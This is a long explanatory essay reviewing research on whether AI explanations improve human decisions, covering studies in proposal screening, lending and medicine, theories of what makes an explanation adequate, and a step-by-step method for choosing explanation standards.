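People may need practice to make good use of an explanation, but most experiments give them little. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice beforehand and no feedback on whether they had been right.

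Berger and colleagues use a stricter standard than Haag. They compare people who have AI assistance with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. In the recruiting example, recruiters who improve from 60% to 76% with the model's help would still fall short if the model alone is right 80% of the time. The employer would have done better to follow the model every time.

By this standard, explanations without feedback on outcomes had an effect of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the effect was 0.30, but the benefit is uncertain because the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. There is stronger evidence that the two conditions differ. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations, which suggests that people used the feedback to learn which explanations accompanied good advice.

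Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and none randomised who received it. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for the characteristics considered in the earlier review, but a randomised experiment would be more convincing.

Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the jobs where people most want explanations. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. A doctor who sends a patient home may learn the outcome weeks later or not at all. Berger and colleagues caution that delayed or noisy feedback can prevent learning. An organisation could let staff practise on past cases instead, but an employer has outcomes only for the people it hired.

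### Written reasons and wrongly rejected proposals

Language models can write a fluent argument for any recommendation, whether or not the argument reflects how they reached the recommendation. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how such arguments affect a real selection process. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 proposals that MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, had received for a health equity challenge. They decided which proposals should reach the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

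Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who had no help. The reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 based a rejection on objective criteria. When it used subjective criteria, screeners who saw the reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts were as susceptible as the others.

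The researchers also had experts rate the proposals, so they could identify good ones that GPT-4 had recommended rejecting. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi says that in these cases, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who also saw reasons.

The paper's conclusions about overall decision quality have become less favourable to explanations with revision. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that AI recommendations improved screening and that adding written reasons did not improve it further. The latest version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because screeners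 given reasons rejected more of the good proposals. A proposal counted as good if experts rated it highly, and nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

Mouse movements showed that screeners who spent more effort examining a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with reasons. They may have found errors by looking more closely, or they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

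Experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), found a smaller effect in the same direction. People caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it explained its answers in prose and 37.5% when it gave the probability that its answer was right. The first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. In August 2026 the researchers replaced it with a more cautious version, which reports that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055) and that no single kind works best everywhere.

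### Choosing not to see an explanation

These experiments show people an explanation, but at work people can often choose whether to look at one. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers with a real $10,000 to lend. An AI had classified one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the paper's December 2025 version.

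Some participants earned a bonus if the borrower repaid the loan. They were more eager to see the predictions than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment, and more likely to avoid the explanations, particularly after learning that the explanations might involve race and gender. When the instructions drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so a general dislike of extra reading cannot be the cause.

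Participants had a financial reason to avoid seeing the explanations. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most. Whether that is a better decision depends on whether the lender values fairness as well as repayment. But it shows that an explanation can change what people do, and that if a bank provides explanations only on request, the staff with the most to gain from a biased model may not ask for them.

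### Evidence from medicine

Clinicians have more training than most participants in these studies, but this does not reliably protect them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray.

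| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have been most useful with the biased model, because they could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. They recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models in this experiment are now old, but with newer ones people would still face the problem Ghassemi and colleagues described: they would have to guess what in the highlighted area influenced the model's prediction.

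Other kinds of explanation may work better for images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals assessed explanations. In several, explanations that used similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the system. Feature attributions such as heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear.

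This differs from Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference, though Haag covered many tasks besides medical images. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. Their review also includes studies in which clinicians only rated explanations and did not use them to make a diagnosis. The review is a better reason to test examples and concepts in larger trials than to choose them now.

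A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared primary care physicians with people who had no clinical role. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), adding explanations to AI recommendations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People may over-rely on AI because checking its answers takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check the answer by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation, which was as hard as reading the passage. Most people in that position accept the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler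 than the task.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how often people accepted wrong advice. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about where to put effort, and that a designer or employer can influence that choice.

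People can also rely on fluent reasons instead of checking a recommendation themselves. Lane and colleagues found that screeners were more likely to agree with GPT-4 when its text was persuasive and consistent across the selection criteria. Neither quality shows that a recommendation is right, since a language model can write a consistent argument for rejecting a good proposal. A screener who reads one may feel that somebody has already examined the proposal.

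An explanation may also lead people to weigh the facts differently. Haag cites an investment experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz in which explanations changed how participants weighed the available information and sometimes made their decisions worse. In hiring, a recruiter who repeatedly sees the employment gap at the top of a list of attributions might start marking applicants down for gaps even when working without the model.

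### Designs that make people think first

If people accept advice to save effort, a system can ask for their own judgement before it shows the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals, along with versions that made people wait for the advice or click to request it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its system by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

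The benefit was greatest for people who already enjoy thinking problems through. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports a similar result from a study of 1,000 students using ChatGPT, and notes that people tend to abandon consumer products that demand mental effort. A hospital can require its doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, but a shopping website could not require this kind of effort from its customers. Hospitals should still check for underreliance, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it when the model is right.

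A more drastic option is to show the explanation and withhold the recommendation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this, also with decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation chose better than those without help but learned nothing they could use later, even if they had made their own choice first. People who saw only the explanation had to work out the answer themselves, and they learned as well as choosing better than those without help.

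Giving people evidence instead of a recommendation does not always help them decide. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* tested a system that showed people evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Participants made limited use of the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Without a recommendation, people can't simply accept the system's answer, but they can still skim the evidence.

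A system can also give the probability that its answer is right, as in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues. The probability is easy to read and helps people see which cases deserve a second look. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time, and it doesn't show what might be wrong with a particular answer.

### When an explanation is likely to help

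An explanation is most likely to help when someone can check it faster than they could do the whole task. If a model rejects an applicant because the file contains no skills test, a recruiter can look for the test in the CV within seconds. But the recruiter would have to assess the applicant from scratch to check a reason like weak leadership potential. The screeners at MIT Solve deferred more to written reasons only for judgements that were hard to check in this way.

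People also need knowledge that isn't in the model, as the team in the pneumonia study had when it distrusted the asthma rule. Without it, they can confirm that an explanation is clear but have no basis for overriding the model's advice.

Even people who have the relevant knowledge may not realise that an explanation would let them use it. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had labelled a loan high risk because of the borrower's two-year employment gap. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, participants now had good reason to disregard the label. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7%.

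An employer could apply this by training recruiters to ask, for each rejection, which recorded fact mattered most and whether they know anything about that fact that was unavailable to the model. Recruiters will ask more reliably if their pay does not depend on agreeing with the model or on how many applications they process per hour.

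## Deciding whether an explanation is adequate

A recruiter who asks which recorded fact mattered most to a rejection can get several true answers. Suppose the employer that uses the screening table writes to the applicant who scored 20, tells them the score, and adds one of these statements:

- "Your employment gap affected your score most."
- "Experience and the skills test count equally, and each counts more than an employment gap."
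- "With both experience and the skills test, you would have passed."
- "Here are the scores for all eight combinations of features. The pass mark is 50."

Researchers would disagree about which statement is best because they use different standards. An explanation might have to match the model, describe causes correctly, make sense to a particular audience, or help someone do something. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that explanation methods already contain assumptions about what an explanation is and whether anyone can know it. An employer that picks a method without choosing a standard therefore accepts the method's assumptions.

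### Faithfulness to the model

The main argument for faithfulness is that most uses of an explanation depend on it. A borrower gains nothing by disputing a reason that the lender's model didn't use, and a developer given an unfaithful explanation may try to fix a fault that the model doesn't have. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but make an exception for people who only want to know whether to rely on a particular answer, since a reason they can check themselves may be enough.

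But a faithful explanation can be useless. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes radiologists who have found a lesion in a mammogram and must decide whether to biopsy it. A good heat map highlights the lesion they have already found, which doesn't help them decide.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. If a simpler model matches a black box completely, the black box was already interpretable. If it doesn't, people need another model to explain the difference, then another to explain that model, and so on. This argument assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole model. The statement that the applicant would have passed with both features leaves out most of the screening table, but it is true, and the employer can confirm it by running the model once.

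### Correct information about causes

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Such an explanation lets people work out what would happen if they changed something. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that the causal model behind a system would show which explanations are right, and that researchers cannot agree on explanations because they have made little effort to find that model.

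Karimi uses structural causal models. Such a model has external variables, which it takes as given, and internal variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes. It also gives the probabilities of the external variables. Suppose a lender adds a borrower's income and savings, in thousands of euros, and requires a total of 65. A borrower with an income of 30 and savings of 20 has a total of 50. If nothing else changed, they would need an income of 45. But suppose savings always equal half of income plus a personal amount. A causal model then answers the question in three steps:

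1. Work out the personal amount from the known facts: 20 − 30/2 = 5.
2. Change income to 40.
3. Recalculate savings as 40/2 + 5 = 25, which brings the total to 65.

An income of 40 would therefore be enough.

Karimi sorts the demands people make of explainable AI into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generated it) and two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work). The other two are why the model made a particular decision and why that decision would differ for another input. Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six accurately and completely if the causal relationships contain no cycles and no common cause is missing from the data. Karimi also proves that any other causal model gives at least one wrong answer.

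The proof that no other model suffices assumes that two different causal models always disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi also defines an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions. Karimi denies that the theorem is a tautology and presents it as an ideal for measuring progress. Statisticians use the best possible classifier, which they rarely have, in the same way.

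The theorem applies to someone who wants all six answers, and few people do. An applicant needs only the screening table to learn what would have happened if the employer's file had been different. They need a causal model to work out what to do next, because one change in their life may cause another. For example, leaving a job to study for the skills test could create an employment gap.

Karimi acknowledges that the true causal model is rarely available. Hidden common causes can mislead researchers, the data they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited observations may fit several causal models. Karimi recommends approximate models that users help to refine, and accepts that correlations may be enough for someone looking only for patterns or biases.

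Even a perfect causal account can fail to explain anything to people. Karimi gives the example of a complete causal model of an image's pixels, which would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they use.

### What people want from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, and argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to Miller, people want to know why one thing happened rather than some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

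A rejected applicant could have several foils in mind. They might ask why they failed rather than passed, why they failed when a friend passed, or why they failed this year after passing last year. The answer to the last question might be that the employer changed the model. The employer's statements also answer different questions. The equal weight of experience and the skills test helps explain why the applicant scored 20 rather than 90, while the statement that both would have led to a pass explains why they failed rather than passed.

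People also expect an explanation to give only a few causes. Miller describes a story of a fatal car accident that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. People choose among causes partly by how unusual they are. They explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, which is present at every launch. They also prefer causes that somebody intended or could have controlled. Statistics alone rarely satisfy them. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too.

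Finally, people treat explanation as a conversation. The speaker leaves out what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask for more. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs. The user asks how the program determined the number of legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. The user then asks why the picture can't be an octopus, and learns that the program only classifies arthropods.

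These findings are better evidence of which explanations people will accept than of which are true. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, participants tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease, even when they had information showing that a combination was more likely. A recruiter with the same habits might blame a rejection on an employment gap because gaps are unusual, although no result in the screening table depends on a gap.

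Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations around the way people reason. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then instructed a language model to explain a classifier's predictions using the same cues, such as whether a review describes a believable experience. In a study of 166 people, these explanations did better than highlighted words on measures including understandability, trust and persuasiveness.

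This is good evidence that shoppers can follow the explanations. But none of the measures tested whether the classifier had used the cues, so the explanations might be persuasive because they repeat what people already believe. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. So an audience's approval is not enough to show that an explanation is adequate, even if the purpose of an explanation is to be understood.

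### Selecting causes without leaving out too much

People want short explanations, but a short one may leave out the cause they need. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied whether a song recommendation program's explanations were sound (correct) and complete (including all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the program but took the most effort. Complete explanations with errors improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, but they also reduced trust. People liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

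Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, although the last aim conflicts with the other two. Their results may not apply to decisions with higher stakes than a song recommendation. For example, an error in the explanation of a loan refusal could lead the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a compromise called the minimally complete explanation, which contains the least information a person needs to understand. How much they need depends on their question. In Miller's example, having six legs fully explains why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider. It doesn't explain why the picture shows a beetle rather than a fly, because both have six legs. That explanation would have to mention the number of eyes.

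An explanation can therefore be short and still be complete for one question. The statement that the applicant would have passed with both features doesn't rule out other ways to pass. If the employer added that nobody passes without both, the two statements together would cover every decision in the table, though not the scores.

This works only if the employer answers the question the applicant asked. An employer that always explains why people failed rather than passed never has to mention that it deducts points for employment gaps. Letting applicants choose the comparison would prevent this.

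### Whether adequacy is a matter of taste

Many definitions make an explanation depend on its audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from research on software systems. All four refer to making something understandable to people, and some also mention the context or the goal. None explicitly requires the explanation to be correct, and the paper proposes adding that requirement.

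Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in a certain language, for a certain audience and purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an accurate representation that is in a language the audience can understand and that achieves its purpose.

Adequacy depends partly on the recipient, since the same explanation can be adequate for a statistician and inadequate for a patient. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) leaves the recipient to decide whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. Recipients are good judges of whether they are still confused, but they usually can't tell whether the explanation is sound, because they can't see the model.

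Under Merry and colleagues' definition, once the audience and purpose are fixed, an investigator can test whether an explanation is accurate, whether people understand it and whether it achieves its purpose. The definition doesn't depend on whether people like the explanation. An applicant might be satisfied with the statement about the employment gap, apply again after a year of steady work, and fail again.

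Taste can still influence which test people choose. Merry and colleagues require that an explanation can be checked by a method its audience accepts as adequate, but an audience might accept a poor method. They partly address this by separating each claim from its evidence. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, and leave a pharmacologist to check the clinical trials. This separation protects a rejected job applicant only if the expert who checks the employer's claim is independent of the employer.

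### Fitness for an action

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help people probe a system, coordinate with it and repair problems, rather than by whether people like them or find them plausible. The Court of Justice applied a similar standard when it asked whether an explanation lets people contest a decision effectively. The advantage of judging explanations this way is that investigators can measure the result, for example by counting how many people with a false entry in their file get it corrected.

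This standard also accounts for faithful explanations that don't help, such as a counterfactual that requires someone to be younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people differ in what they can change. A developer may be able to change the training data, while a doctor who uses the model may have no authority to retrain it.

But an explanation can serve the wrong person's purpose. Miller notes that the person giving an explanation may want to persuade, in which case a convincing explanation may serve them better than a true one. An employer that wanted fewer complaints might choose the statement about the employment gap, because applicants can't undo a gap and may give up. Fitness for action is therefore a safe standard only if it specifies whose action counts and requires accuracy. It also doesn't suit people such as a scientist who wants to understand a model without planning to do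 anything with it.

### Judging the four statements

The table applies the standards to the employer's statements, with separate columns for two things the applicant might want to do.

| Statement | Faithful to the model | Correct about causes | Clear to the applicant | Helps them pass next time | Helps them object to the use of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap affected the score most | Only for single changes | For the score, but not the rejection | Yes, but easy to misread | No, it misleads | Yes |
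| Experience and the test count equally, and more than the gap | Only for some reference cases | Gives an average, not the effect of one change | Yes, but omits that both are needed | Partly | Partly |
| Both would have led to a pass | Yes, for the decision | For one change | Yes | Yes | No |
| All eight scores and the pass mark | Yes | For any change to the file | With some effort | Yes, with some effort | Yes |

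The entries on clarity are guesses, which an employer would have to test on real applicants.

The explanations rank differently in different columns. The eight scores are the most faithful explanation but take the most effort to read. For an applicant who wants to pass next time, the statement about both features is better than the one about the gap. The statement about the gap is better for someone who wants to complain that the employer penalises career breaks, because the other statement never mentions gaps.

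The ranking changes again for an applicant who suspects an error in the file. The applicant can tell from the full table that the employer recorded none of the three features, because only one row has a score of 20. They can tell from the statement about both features only that at least one of the two was missing, so an applicant who has experience but hasn't taken the test wouldn't find out that the employer had failed to record their experience.

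An employer with a model this small could send the full table and a sentence explaining how to pass. If the model had many more features, the table would be too long to read, so the most faithful explanation would also be the hardest to understand.

### How researchers define and test their goals

In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences:

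| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Show a practical effect, such as helping to debug a model | 76% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A 12% error rate could account for much of a result as low as 11%, so the smallest figures are rough, but it could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

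Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 70.6% of them academics. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4% had chosen one because rigorous research supported it. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

When asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Only 11.8% had run a user study. Another 14.7% assumed, without checking, that their explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations, which is a test of plausibility.

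About three-quarters of the respondents still felt the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, since even a faulty explanation can lead a developer to look in a useful place. But people who found the methods helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and many of them had no reliable way to tell whether the explanations were correct.

The paper recommends that researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom, which properties the explanation needs, and what people will be able to do with it. It also proposes checking automatic measures against human performance. For example, researchers should test whether people doing a particular task make better decisions when explanations are more stable, rather than assume that they do. If they do, measuring stability is a cheaper complement to user studies, though it cannot fully replace them.

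Its checklist for new papers has five items:

- a precise definition of the goal
- claims that an experiment could prove wrong
- a test of faithfulness that suits the goal
- a specific practical use
- an evaluation with users in the intended setting

Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, admits in a personal account, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that the team's own papers don't always meet these criteria. Srinivas doesn't expect every paper to meet all of them, but suggests that researchers consider removing claims that are hard to prove wrong.

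One of the three objections that Moshkovitz and colleagues answer is that many existing methods are broken, so a theory built on them would be wasted effort. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for judging future methods, rather than theorems about current ones. Another objection is that practical experiments bring faster progress. They accept that this may be true in the short run but expect sound principles to save more work later, though they can't yet support this prediction with results.

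The remaining objection is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it, so explainable AI might also succeed without one. This objection has the most convincing reply, which is that deep learning researchers could see their error rates falling on shared tests, but researchers in explainable AI have no comparable measure of progress.

Srinivas hopes that the field will eventually have an equivalent of ImageNet, which became the standard test for image recognition. A single test seems unlikely to work if adequacy depends on the audience and purpose. The employer's statements would rank differently on a test of how well they help applicants pass than on a test of how well they help find errors in applicants' files. Separate tests for common tasks, such as debugging a model or contesting a loan refusal, would be more realistic.

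### Whether human explanations should set the bar

People often can't explain their own decisions correctly either. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of someone who says they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was their handedness. Nobody can read a doctor's reasoning from their brain activity, yet patients trust doctors whose competence other experts have certified. If people accept decisions from doctors and recruiters without a reliable explanation, it may seem unfair to expect more from software.

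Afroogh and colleagues conclude that experts should verify and certify the performance of black-box models instead of trying to explain them to end users. Certification is a reasonable way to decide whether to use a model. But even an accurate model makes mistakes about some people, and a rejected applicant would not learn from certification which entry in their file to dispute.

The comparison also leaves out the checks on human explanations. Colleagues can question a doctor's reasons, and a higher court can overturn a judge's. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that other people correct human errors and that AI systems lack an equivalent. A fault in widely used hiring software can also affect applicants to many employers, while a recruiter's unconscious habit affects only the applicants they see.

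Software is also easier to test. An employer can put the same job application through screening software a thousand times, with and without an employment gap, but a recruiter would remember the earlier versions. It is therefore reasonable to expect more faithful explanations from software than from people, at least for questions that such tests can answer. Human explanations are a better guide to the form an explanation should take, because people are used to short answers that address their question and let them ask another.

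### Fixing the standard before choosing a method

An organisation that chooses its method first may be tempted to pick whatever standard the method meets. It can avoid this by making its decisions in the following order:

1. Name the person who will receive the explanation and what they need to do with it. If people have several purposes, go through the remaining steps for each one.
2. Write their question as a comparison, such as "Why did I fail rather than pass?" Ask some of them whether this is what they want to know.
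3. Decide whether the answer is about the data, the model or the world. Advice about what to change in the world needs evidence about causes as well as access to the model.
4. List what the explanation must include and what it may leave out, and decide how often it may be wrong.
5. Choose a test of accuracy and a test with people from the intended audience, and set the results that would count as failure.
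6. Compare methods, and use the simplest one that passes both tests. If none does, consider an interpretable model or leave the decision to a person.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the model or the purpose changes.

For rejected applicants who want to try again, the employer with the screening table might require an explanation that names every feature they need and never recommends a change that leads to another rejection. To test its accuracy, the employer would apply the recommended changes to each type of rejected applicant and rerun the model. The employer could also show the letter to 20 applicants, ask what they would do next, and count the letter as a failure if more than two gave an answer that would not lead to a pass.

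A counterfactual search could meet these requirements. A list of Shapley values probably could not, because it doesn't show that applicants need both experience and the skills test. For applicants who want to object to the use of employment gaps, the employer would have to start again from the first step, and the counterfactual would fail because it leaves out the gap.
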